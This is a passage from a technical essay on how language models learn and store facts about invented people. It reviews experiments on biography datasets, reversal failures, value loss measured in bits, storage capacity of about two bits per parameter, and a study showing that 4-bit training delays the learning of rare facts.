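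In those pairs, only the name and the marker come before the answer, so the model has to connect the answer with the name. That fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu and colleagues used a model that could already answer questions, gave it only a few hundred facts, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens.

### Mixing in questions from the start

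Another remedy is mixed training, in which a model learns from everybody's biography and the training half's questions together. It reached the 86.6 percent mentioned earlier with only one fixed biography per person.

The order in which the model learned helps explain why. Its first-token accuracy rose on the training half's questions first, then on the same people's biographies, some time later on the test half's biographies, and last on the test half's questions. The model seems to have learned from the questions how to retrieve a value from a name, and then done the same for people it knew only from biographies.

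Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers before the textbook. Questions made up 80 percent of the training data, and a higher share gave better results. Ordinary training text contains much less of this material. Allen-Zhu and Li note that about 2 percent of Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* examines why mixing works better than training in two stages. The experiments use three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, already trained on general text, and 10,000 invented people with one fixed-order biography each. One copy of each model trains on the biographies and then on questions about half of the people. Another copy trains on the same material shuffled together.

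The mixed copies scored more than 38 points higher on questions about the remaining people. Both kinds of copy could recite most of the biographies and answer at least 98 percent of the questions they had trained on, so the difference lay in retrieving the facts. Extra training does not seem to explain the difference. Based on the batch sizes and numbers of updates, the Llama copies trained in two stages processed about 320,000 examples, and the mixed ones processed about 338,000.

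According to the paper, every stretch of updates in mixed training has to improve both formats. The easiest way to do this is for a question about somebody's job and a biography sentence about it to put the model in a similar internal state, from which it can produce the same answer. In two-stage training, the biographies come first, and the model can learn a method that works only for them.

The most direct evidence comes from shortening the biography. The paper trains classifiers to predict a person's job from the model's final state after either all the text before the job or only the name and the phrase that introduces the job, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". With the short input, the classifier for the mixed model kept 81.6 percent of its full-text accuracy, compared with 47.8 percent for the two-stage model. Both inputs make clear which attribute comes next, so this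 comparison avoids the weakness of the position probe.

The paper also compares internal states directly and finds that, for jobs, the biography and the question led to similar states for 76 percent of people in the mixed model and 20 percent in the two-stage model. I would give these figures less weight on their own, because the method chooses which parts of the state to compare partly by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

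### When the two formats compete

Mixing questions into the training data can also make a model worse at recalling facts in biographies. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models with 35 million parameters on 15,000 invented people. They wrote every fact both as part of a biography and as a question with its answer, with ten phrasings in each format. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8 percent of the facts when tested on biographies. When the training data also contained the questions, that score fell to 18.8 percent, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100 percent.

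A third model shows that the two formats were interfering with each other. Howe and Wingate gave it a separate vocabulary for each format, so that "Stanford" in a biography and "Stanford" in a question were unrelated tokens. This model couldn't transfer anything between the formats, and it scored about zero when they trained it on a fact in one format and tested it in the other. But it recalled 51.5 percent of the facts in biographies, nearly three times as many as the ordinary model, which uses the same vocabulary for both formats.

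Howe and Wingate attribute the loss to competition for limited capacity, which favors the less ambiguous format. The interference is clear, but lack of storage may not be the cause. If each person in their dataset carries about as much information as one in bioS, the whole population carries roughly 0.7 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the model could store about 70 million bits. The obstacle may have been how these models learned. The model with separate vocabularies also had extra parameters, because it needed an entry for every token in both.

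The near-perfect question score doesn't show that the model can extract facts from the biographies either, because the training data contained questions about everybody. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, the data included no questions about people in the test half, and the model eventually learned both formats almost perfectly. Anyone who mixes formats should report both the biography score and the question score, and keep questions about some people out of training.

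### Learning from well-covered people

A third remedy is to add well-covered people, or "celebrities", to the training data. This raised the score for the original people, who had one biography each, from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities and left the original people's biographies unchanged.

The starting point here is the dataset with a single shuffle, not the basic one that gave 9.7 percent. The choice of dataset matters because the benefit depends on how similar the two groups' biographies are. The gain was smaller when the original group's sentences stayed in a fixed order while the celebrities' were shuffled, and when only the original group's biographies repeated the full name. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia articles and books didn't solve the problem, although it presumably taught the model more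 English.

Probing showed that the original group's facts had become easier to read from their names. The model apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to look facts up by name, and it applied this to people whose own biographies would have allowed the shortcut. Zucchet and colleagues found that a few people who appear often can help a model past the plateau, so that it starts to learn facts about others sooner. Well-covered people can also affect how the model stores those facts.

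### Facts the model can state but not use

A model that can answer questions about a fact may still fail when a task uses that fact differently. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li reversed the questions, asking for the name of a person with a given birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Accuracy was close to zero, even when they asked only for the first name, used mixed training or gave each person five varied biographies. It improved only when the training biographies put some of the facts before the name.

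Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help, even though the name then often came after several facts. The model could copy the name from the first sentence, so predicting it didn't require learning to identify a person from their details.

Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that reverse search is impossible unless the training data already contains the reversed order now looks too strong. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data of a one-billion-parameter model. Success on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50 percent, even though the added sentences contained no information about how Alice relates to anyone else.

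A model that succeeds at reverse search may not have learned a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce reversal failures and found that they work only if the model has to predict the name at some point in training. Their measurements suggest that the models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failures to the order of the training text, and finds that showing a model both orders largely removes them.

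Simple classification is hard too. Allen-Zhu and Li asked a model that could state almost everybody's birth date whether each person was born in an even month. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it was right 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 50,000 people, it reached 95.3 percent. On a similar task that sorted majors into five groups, it reached only 31.6 percent with 50,000 people, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the model first wrote out the month or major, it scored above 99 percent on both tasks with the same number of people.

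Allen-Zhu and Li's conference slides put accuracy on the even-month task at 50 percent, no better than chance. The detailed results show that the model does learn the task, but needs thousands of examples to sort twelve months into two groups.

### What a high biography score establishes

A high score in the training context shows that the model can predict the value from the preceding text, but not that it has tied the value to the person. In the basic dataset, the probe identified the employer 99.5 percent of the time at the end of the usual sequence of sentences, but the model correctly answered only 1.1 percent of questions about employers.

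This objection is weaker for later datasets, which use fresh text for each exposure and repeat the full name. In the closest version Allen-Zhu and Li tested, which used five reworded and shuffled biographies that repeat the name, the model answered 93.7 percent of employer questions and 97.9 percent of questions about majors. For people who appear often in such a dataset, a high biography score is probably a good sign that the model could learn to answer questions about them.

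Held-out templates add some protection, but the model could still work from the birth date and city if the rest of the biography is in the prompt. The prompt should be a single sentence with the full name. A tester can also score each value twice, once in that short prompt and once at the end of the full biography. If the second score is much higher, the model is relying on the other facts.

A short prompt with new wording still runs from the name to the value, and other changes may matter more than wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 commercial and open models on facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the original passage up to the missing fact, or the same passage followed by a question. Without extra reasoning, however, they failed to answer questions reliably in both directions for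 26 to 34 percent of all the facts. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but reversing it often did, so a test that varied only the wording would have missed this weakness. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question ran in the original direction and 74 percent when it was reversed.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison, everybody had about 540 exposures, and only the variety of the texts changed. When a dataset has a new biography for every exposure, variety and exposure rise together. Someone who appears 256 times has up to 256 different texts, while someone who appears once has one text, with the facts in one order. A curve of recall against exposure therefore combines the effect of seeing a fact more often with the effect of seeing it in more ways. The celebrity experiment suggests that varied texts about frequent people may partly make up for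 the lack of variety in texts about rare people, but it doesn't show how much this helps at two or four exposures.

A researcher could separate the two effects by using a new text for every exposure for some people in each exposure group and repeating the same text for the others. The question test need not take much compute if it is run only once, at the end of training. The researcher could fine-tune a copy of the finished model on questions about half of each group and test it on the other half. This would show how many exposures a model needs before it can answer a question, which may be more than it needs to finish a sentence.

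## Measuring stored knowledge in bits

Accuracy depends only on the model's top predictions, whether a test scores one token or the whole value. But a model gives every token a probability, and these probabilities show how much it has learned about facts it still gets wrong. Value loss measures this by adding up the cross-entropy, −log₂ *p*, over all the tokens of the correct value, then averaging these totals over people and attributes.

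### The loss of a model that knows no individuals

The probability of a whole value is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the value's loss (its negative log probability) is the sum of its tokens' losses. Suppose that after "Orla Denham Voss was born on", a model gives "June" a probability of 1/2, then "14" 1/4, the comma 1 and "1987" 1/8. The losses are 1, 2, 0 and 3 bits. They add up to 6 bits, which is −log₂ of the full date's probability, 1/64. If another tokenizer split the year into four digits and the model gave the date the same probability, the total would still be 6 bits, but the average per token would drop from 1.5 to 0.86 bits. Zucchet and colleagues therefore don't divide by the number of tokens.

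Ordinary training loss is a poor measure of stored knowledge because most tokens in a biography carry no facts. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" without learning any facts about the people described.

A model with no knowledge of individuals has to give everybody the same probabilities. If a share *f* of people have a certain value and the model gives that value probability *q*, its average loss is −Σ *f* log₂ *q*, summed over all values. This loss is lowest when every *q* equals *f*, and the minimum is the entropy of the values, −Σ *f* log₂ *f*. For *n* equally common values, the entropy is log₂ *n*. Zucchet and colleagues call this minimum loss the no-knowledge baseline. The number of bits by which a model's loss falls below the baseline measures its knowledge about individuals.

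The baseline needs a small correction for long lists. bioS has 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, and by chance about 23 percent of the dates belong to nobody while others belong to two or three people. A model that had learned how many people have each date, but not who they are, would reach a loss of about 15.5 bits instead of 16.0. A tester can avoid this error by calculating the entropy from the generated population instead of the length of the list. For 200 cities, the difference is about a thousandth of a bit.

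### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each name the right birth city for half of the people in a test. There are 200 equally common cities, so the baseline is 7.64 bits. Each city is a single token, so first-token accuracy equals whole-value accuracy.

| Model | Probability of the right city, correct half | Probability of the right city, wrong half | Accuracy | Value loss | Bits below the baseline |
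|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0.5% | 50% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| B | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| C | 98% | 0.01% | 50% | 6.7 | 1.0 |

Model A has stored the city for half of the people and spreads probability almost evenly across cities for the rest. Model B has learned something about everybody. When its top guess is wrong, it gives that city 50 percent probability and the right one 25 percent. Model C is like Model A, except that it gives 98 percent probability to a wrong city when it hasn't stored the right one.

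For the half that model B gets wrong, the probability of the right city has risen from 0.5 to 25 percent. That is a gain of 5.6 of the 7.6 bits, but it doesn't change accuracy. Whole-value accuracy can miss even more when values have several tokens, because every token has to be right before the score changes. Value loss is therefore the better measure for rare facts, where models trained by two methods may both have near-zero accuracy although one has learned much more. It also avoids overstating partial knowledge, as first-token accuracy can. A model that knows only birth months gets every first token right, but its loss on the full date is still 12.5 of 16 bits.

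Value loss can also mislead, because a confident error raises it sharply. Model C gets as many cities right as model A, but its loss implies only a quarter as many bits. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a trained model on new people. Its loss on the original people rose close to the baseline, which suggests that it had forgotten everything, yet it still got some facts about them right. A report therefore needs both value loss and accuracy.

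### Confident errors about people the model has never seen

Accuracy is of little use for studying how a model treats unfamiliar people. Suppose the model arbitrarily picks one of the 200 cities for an unknown person and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. It will be right 0.5 percent of the time, however confident it is. Its average loss, however, rises with its confidence, from 7.6 bits if it gives every city the same probability to 8.6 bits if it gives its pick 50 percent and 10.9 bits if it gives it 90 percent. The excess over 7.6 bits measures how overconfident the model is.

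Zucchet and colleagues used this method to find that models begin to make confident errors at about the same time as they acquire knowledge. They suggest that such errors may accompany correct recall in current language models. One possible reason is that an unfamiliar name resembles names the model has learned, so the same lookup returns another person's details.

Zucchet and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the average probability of the top token and the average entropy of the predictions. The model was less sure about unseen people, so a confidence threshold should catch some of the errors. The two averages don't show how far the groups overlap, so it is unclear how many errors it would catch. They suspect that the gap would narrow if a model of fixed size had to store more people, because the internal representations of their names would lie closer together. They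 left a proper test to future work.

Overconfidence also complicates the scoring of rare people. A model may treat somebody it has seen twice much like somebody it has never seen. In a dataset with unequal frequencies, the loss for the rarest group can then exceed the baseline, and subtracting it from the baseline gives a negative number of bits. This happens because the model's probabilities are too extreme for what it has stored. One remedy is to choose a degree of flattening on a separate group of people, apply it to all the model's probabilities, and recalculate the loss.

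### Why lower loss requires more storage

In their capacity paper, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a model's loss puts a lower limit on the number of bits in its weights. The simplest case has *N* people and one attribute, with *T* equally likely values. The argument goes as follows:

1. There are *T*ᴺ possible datasets. For ten people and four cities, that is 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million.
2. If the weights take up *B* bits, they have at most 2ᴮ possible settings. Training picks one of these settings for each dataset.
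3. Take any one setting and let the model draw an answer for every person according to its probabilities. Each possible dataset is one complete set of answers, so the probabilities of all the datasets under this setting add up to at most 1.
4. Adding these sums over all the settings gives at most 2ᴮ. The probability of each dataset under the setting that training picked for it is one of the terms in this total. Averaged over the *T*ᴺ datasets, that probability is therefore at most 2ᴮ / *T*ᴺ.
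5. The total value loss is −log₂ of the probability of the whole dataset. Since an average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, the average total loss is at least *N* log₂ *T* − *B*.

Rearranging gives

*B* ≥ *N* × (log₂ *T* − value loss)

The bracketed term is the baseline minus the value loss, so each bit of knowledge about a person takes at least one bit of storage. In the example with ten people, a model with five bits of weights must have an average total loss of at least 15 of the 20 bits.

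The limit holds on average over randomly generated datasets. No such limit could hold for one fixed dataset, because a programmer could write its answers into the architecture, and the weights would not need to store them.

The full result, Theorem 3.2 in the paper, adds two terms. One is for the names, since the model also has to learn which of the *N*₀ possible names occur. The other is for the lists of possible values, and it matters in bioD, where the lists consist of random strings. For bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the term for the lists, as if the model already knew which universities exist. Apart from small corrections, this gives

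stored bits ≥ *N* × (log₂ *N*₀ − name loss) + *N* × (47.6 − value loss per person)

Here the value loss is summed over all of a person's attributes, and 47.6 bits is the information in one person's attributes and pronoun. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ *N*, because all *N* names are equally likely at the start of a new biography.

The formula counts stored information even when the model can't use it to answer questions. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored almost two bits per parameter but could answer almost no questions about the facts. With varied biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that most of the stored facts were also extractable. Accuracy on questions was noticeably lower, by a factor of 1.2, only for models at the limit of their capacity.

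### Applying the bound to one model

One of the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained for 1,000 exposures per person learned the biographies of 10 million people. It is a 20-layer GPT-2-style transformer that represents each token by 1,024 numbers at every layer.

- **Names:** log₂(160 million / 10 million) = 4 bits per person.
- **All information:** (4 + 47.6) × 10 million = 516 million bits.
- **Parameters in the layers:** about 12 × 1,024² × 20 = 252 million.
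- **Parameters in the embedding table:** 3,275 × 1,024 = 3.4 million. This table holds the numbers that represent each token on the model's list.
- **Highest possible ratio:** 516 / 255 = 2.02 bits per parameter.

The measured ratio was about 2, so the model had stored nearly everything. If the ratio had been exactly 2.0, the model would have been missing only about half a bit per person. Training took eight and a half days on 64 A100 processors.

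The ratio depends on which parameters are counted. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but only 3,275 of them occur in the biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li count only the embeddings for those tokens. With the full embedding table, the model would have 303 million parameters and a ratio of 1.7.

A model that stores facts efficiently can still have a low ratio if its training data contain too little information. If the same model had learned one million people's biographies perfectly, it would have stored only 0.2 bits per parameter. A capacity figure is therefore informative only when the data contain about as much information as the model can hold, and a report should give the highest ratio the data allow next to the measured one.

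### Two bits per parameter

After 1,000 exposures to each person, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter for populations of 10,000 to 10 million, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned their data almost perfectly. The network's shape made little difference. Even transformers without feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, came close to 2 bits per parameter.

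After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture mattered more at this stage, and models built like Llama and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2-style ones. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to their type of feed-forward layer, which trains more slowly. Comparing architectures at one exposure count can therefore reflect learning speed rather than capacity.

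The same number of exposures also leaves less knowledge stored when other text competes for the model's capacity. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens described other people, drawn from a population of 100 million, so large that hardly anyone appeared twice. With 100 exposures to the people in the test, the model stored up to 20 times less about them than it did without the extra text. With 300 exposures, the loss was still threefold. Extra text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did not reduce what the model stored about the people in the test. Putting a marker in front of every biography of the people in the test reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, apparently because the model learned which texts were worth storing.

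Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how precisely a model has to store its weights. They trained models in 16-bit arithmetic, then rounded the weights to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, even for models already storing 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Since an 8-bit number can't hold more than 8 bits, these models used at least a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, but a model trained with the coarser numbers from the start could adapt to them.

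### Higher estimates

Other experiments have found more than the 2 bits per parameter that *Physics of Language Models* presents as a nearly universal limit. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small two-layer models learned a random table that assigns a number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers. Each entry carries 9 bits, and the models stored 2.9 bits per parameter. Models with only their embeddings trained, and the rest of the network left at its random starting values, stored 0.4 bits per trained parameter.

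*How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It separates what a model has stored about particular training texts from what it has learned about the process that produced them. It measures capacity using random sequences, which have no general pattern to learn.

The difference between 2 and 3.6 probably comes partly from the data. Every token in a random sequence carries information, and the measurement counts all of it. A model trained on biographies also has to learn the sentence patterns, the lists of values and how to combine the parts of a name, which the bioS formula doesn't count. Neither figure applies to every model and text.

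### Does capacity grow faster than the number of parameters?

All these estimates assume that a model needs parameters in proportion to the information it stores. Basareh and colleagues report a different pattern. They measured a network's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, and looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could recall every fact. They used between 45 and 49,920 facts and gave each up to 40,000 exposures. The width this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

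width ≈ 2.756 × ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

Ten times as many facts thus require only about six more units of width. Data that followed a power law gave similar results, though only up to 12,480 facts. A statistical test rejected both linear and power-law growth, but the rejection of power-law growth depends on the largest datasets. With 6,240 facts or fewer, the test could not distinguish power-law growth from logarithmic growth.

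The table shows how much information these networks held, with and without the embedding table among the parameters.

| Facts | Smallest width (average of three runs) | Share of parameters outside the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
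| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The fourth column can't be a real storage rate because, by the counting argument above, a 32-bit number can't hold 152 bits. Most of the information must be in the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues give every subject and object its own token, so the largest dataset needs 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, and the table grows in proportion to the number of facts. With the table included, the capacity settles at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

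In the bioS model with 10 million people, by contrast, the embedding table holds only 1.3 percent of the parameters. The names are combinations of the same few thousand tokens, so no person has their own row in the table, and the other layers have to store the facts.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues shrank the table while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. They moved from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the table's list of tokens 48 times shorter. The smallest width rose from 6 to 45 because the network had to make up for the smaller table. Their figures work out at 2.2 bits per parameter overall before the change and 1.8 after it, although the share of parameters outside the table rose from 1 to 74 percent. This suggests that total capacity still grows roughly in line with the total number of parameters, and that the logarithmic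 rule describes only the part of the model attached to an ever larger table. As Basareh and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show how width would grow with the number of facts if the table stayed the same size.

They attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to tuning and training length. When they optimized only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew as roughly the three-quarters power of the number of facts, so the parameters outside the table grew faster than the facts. The logarithmic pattern appeared only when they also tuned the weight decay and the way the learning rate falls during training. A study that tunes small models well and large ones badly can therefore get the wrong growth rate, even if each model's measurement is accurate.

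A network only just wide enough for the task learns very slowly, so an experimenter who stops training early will conclude that the task needs a wider one. But training for up to 40,000 exposures gave at most about 2.2 bits per parameter, not much more than the roughly 2 bits reached after 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments. The comparison is rough, because Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall of every fact, whereas the formula for bioS also counts partial knowledge.

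One of their results suggests that 2 bits per parameter is not a firm ceiling. A network based on the newer OLMo-3 design stored 6,240 facts, or 68,780 bits, with a width of only 6. That is about 5 bits per parameter if the network uses one table for both reading and predicting tokens, as their GPT-2 version does, and about 2.7 if it uses two.

Every answer in these experiments is a single token, so first-token accuracy and whole-value accuracy are identical, and a perfect score means the network has stored all the information in the facts. The subjects are single tokens too. The network never has to recognize a person from three common names or find the fact in a sentence, so the results don't show how much capacity those tasks would take.

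### Requiring the same answer in several formats

Value loss gives credit for partial knowledge. A stricter measure counts a fact's bits only when the model recalls the fact reliably. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (Piterbarg, McLeish et al., 2026) uses such a measure to compare ways of training looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The model must give the exact value on at least four of five templates for a fact to count. Each fact that counts adds log₂ of the number of possible values, so a birth month adds 3.58 bits.

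Each invented person in this dataset has a birth city, birth day, birth month, university, major and employer, for a total of 33.39 bits per person. The total is lower than in bioS partly because there is no birth year.

The rule penalizes recall that depends on the format. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each template, independently of the others, it passes only 34 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance on each, it passes 92 percent of the time.

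Requiring a correct answer on all five templates protects less against guessing than value loss does, because a model that guesses may give the same answer every time. A model that always answers "June" is correct on all five templates for a twelfth of the people, so it scores an average of 0.3 bits per person for birth months. Under value loss, a model without knowledge of individuals scores zero. Scores under the two rules are therefore not interchangeable, even though both are in bits per person.

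The five templates present the facts in different orders, but the model saw all five in training. Passing four of them shows that the model can recall a fact in several familiar formats. Testing recall in unfamiliar formats would require applying the same rule to held-out templates.

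## A full study examined: does 4-bit training slow the learning of rare facts?

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and the fewer bits it uses, the more it has to round. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* gives the example of a format that has 3 and 4 but nothing in between, so 3.2 becomes 3.

Developers accept some rounding because it makes training faster. NVIDIA's recent chips support a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 numbers. The newest of these chips run up to six times as fast with NVFP4 as with 16-bit numbers.

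Developers mostly check that the rounding does no harm by looking at the loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model whose validation loss stayed within 1 percent of an 8-bit model's for most of training and ended about 1.5 percent above it, with similar benchmark scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap below 0.4 percent for a 550-billion-parameter model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) also compares 4-bit methods by how far their loss exceeds that of 16-bit training.

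Lu and Zhang asked whether models with nearly the same loss have learned rare facts equally well. They scored recall in several ways, which shows how much the answer depends on using first-token accuracy.

### The design

Lu and Zhang trained small transformers on the same biographies in the same order, some with 16-bit arithmetic and some with simulated 4-bit arithmetic. The roughly 20,000 invented people are divided into the nine exposure groups described earlier, in which each person appears between 1 and 256 times. The main score is first-token accuracy, and the main comparisons use six seeds (random starting points). In a second set of runs, the biographies make up about 7 percent of the training tokens and the rest is web text.

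Both kinds of model learn the same facts, so a fact that happens to be difficult is difficult for both. The choice of the 200 people tested in each group also matters little. When Lu and Zhang redrew the tested people as well as the seeds in their statistical analysis, the uncertainty range hardly widened.

### Working out an exposure multiplier

Lu and Zhang measure how many more exposures the 4-bit model needs to reach the same recall. On a graph of recall against exposures, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

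| Exposures | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after 16-bit training | 30% | 70% | 98% |
| Recall after 4-bit training | 14% | 54% | 94% |

1. Count exposures in doublings, so that 4 exposures are 2 doublings, 8 are 3 and 16 are 4.
2. Pick a recall level, such as 50 percent.
3. The 16-bit model climbs from 30 to 70 percent between 2 and 3 doublings. It reaches 50 percent halfway, at 2.5 doublings, or about 5.7 exposures.
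4. The 4-bit model climbs from 14 to 54 percent over the same stretch. It reaches 50 percent nine-tenths of the way along, at 2.9 doublings, or about 7.5 exposures.
5. The gap is 0.4 doublings, and 2^0.4 is about 1.32. The 4-bit model needs 1.32 times as many exposures.

The horizontal gap is also 0.4 doublings at 30 and at 70 percent recall. The vertical difference varies much more. It is 16 points at 8 exposures but only 4 at 16, so if a paper reported only the difference in recall, the same delay could look large or small depending on which exposure group was reported. Lu and Zhang average the horizontal gap over recall levels from 20 to 80 percent and convert the average to a multiplier.

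The study's actual result for biographies alone is also 1.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.50. With web text it is 1.52 (1.35 to 1.71). Validation loss rose by only about 0.5 percent for biographies alone and 2 percent with web text. For biographies alone, a coarser 4-bit format needed 1.61 times as many exposures and an 8-bit format 1.11 times, although the 8-bit interval just reaches 1. The number of exposures needed rises as precision falls, as it should if rounding is the cause.

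The delay is somewhat larger where recall is low. For biographies alone, the multiplier is 1.38 at 30 percent recall and 1.26 at 70 percent. Lu and Zhang found that drawing straight lines between groups that differ by a factor of two explains only a small part of this difference.

Another possible explanation is that the training settings suited 16-bit arithmetic better. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Lu and Zhang tried three learning rates, and both formats recalled rare facts best at the same one. They then repeated the comparison with three seeds they had not used to choose the rate, and still found a multiplier of 1.27 (1.02 to 1.58). Three rates are few, but trying them in both formats is fairer than tuning one format and reusing its settings for the other.

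The delay seems to come partly from noise in the updates. When Lu and Zhang used 4-bit arithmetic only to calculate the weight updates, the loss rose by 0.1 percent, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures. Adding random noise of about the same size to 16-bit training had a similar effect.

### Why the loss barely changes

In the biography-only runs, half of all value tokens in the validation text belong to the most frequent of the nine groups, and both models recall the facts in that group.

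4-bit training raised the loss on value tokens by 0.67 to 0.85 nats for people who appeared one to four times, but by at most 0.07 nats for people who appeared 32 times or more. The average increase is 0.32 nats when all facts are weighted equally and 0.04 nats when they are weighted by how often they appear. Including names and stock phrases in the average shrinks the difference further.

The validation text for the web-text runs is ordinary web text that contains none of the biographies, so the validation loss doesn't measure how well the model learned the invented facts.

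At the end of the biography-only runs, the 4-bit model was 11 to 12 points behind in recall of facts it had seen two to four times, and within a point on those it had seen 32 times or more. Earlier in training, the gap was in frequently seen facts, and it moved towards rarer ones as the model learned. With web text, where facts need more exposures, the largest final gap was 17 points, at 32 exposures. A tester who checked only well-known people in the finished model could easily miss the difference.

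Choosing a remedy by its effect on the loss can mislead in the same way. Lu and Zhang adapted NVIDIA's published training method to their small models. On biographies alone, the method removed 60 percent of the loss gap but only 42 percent of the extra exposures needed to learn a fact, measured in doublings. With web text added, the figures were 41 and 12 percent, though the 12 percent comes from three seeds and is very uncertain.

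They also tried switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training, as *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* suggests for reducing the loss gap. Among facts with at most eight exposures, those that appeared only before the switch kept their full deficit, while those that appeared only afterwards still had about half of it, despite being learned in 16-bit arithmetic. This may be because 4-bit training had delayed the general skill of looking up facts by name, which Zucchet and colleagues' models acquired during the plateau.

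NVIDIA monitored the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra by switching copies of the model to 16-bit arithmetic at three points and comparing the loss. If large models behave like Lu and Zhang's small ones, a check like this could show almost no gap while the model was still behind on rare facts.

### Changing the score

The table gives the multipliers for NVFP4 under four scores. In the first two columns of results, both models have trained on the same amount of text. In the last two, Lu and Zhang compare the 4-bit model with an earlier copy of the 16-bit model that has the same validation loss, to test whether 4-bit training delays the learning of rare facts more than it delays learning in general.

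| Score | Same text, biographies alone | Same text, with web text | Same loss, biographies alone | Same loss, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |
| Whole value | 1.31 (1.16–1.48) | 1.51 (1.37–1.68) | 1.24 (1.13–1.35) | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) |
| First token, with 16-bit arithmetic during the test | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 1.30 (1.13–1.50) | 1.21 (1.10–1.34) | 1.11 (0.97–1.26) |
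| Probability of the whole value | 1.32 (1.06–1.64) | 1.46 (1.24–1.72) | 1.19 (0.99–1.43) | 1.09 (0.90–1.31) |

Scoring the whole value rather than just the first token makes almost no difference. This matters most for the web-text runs, where many universities and companies share a first token, and the multiplier there changes only from 1.52 to 1.51. Across the main comparison of formats and training methods, no multiplier changes by more than 0.07.

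A 4-bit model might also have learned a fact but rank the correct answer just below a wrong one. To test this, Lu and Zhang counted a response as correct if the right answer was among the model's top five predictions. On three seeds of the biography-only runs, this lowered the multiplier from 1.36 to 1.30, so near misses explain little of the delay.

The change in the third row of the table makes a larger difference. A 4-bit model normally rounds its numbers during the test as well as during training, and this can produce a wrong answer even when the weights contain the right one. Running the test in 16-bit arithmetic removes that error. Lu and Zhang calculate that the error accounts for 15 percent of the 4-bit model's shortfall on biographies alone and 37 percent with web text.

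With the same amount of training text, the 4-bit model needs more exposures under every score, and all the intervals exclude 1. The evidence is weaker that 4-bit training slows the learning of rare facts by more than the difference in loss would explain. When the models are compared at the same loss, three of the eight intervals include 1, two of them for web text.

The columns also show that a small percentage difference in loss can mean a substantial delay. With web text, comparing at the same loss lowers the first-token multiplier from 1.52 to 1.22, which removes about half of the delay, measured in doublings. A developer who saw a 2 percent loss gap would have had some warning if they knew how much training it takes to close it.

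### When a flawed score can support a comparison

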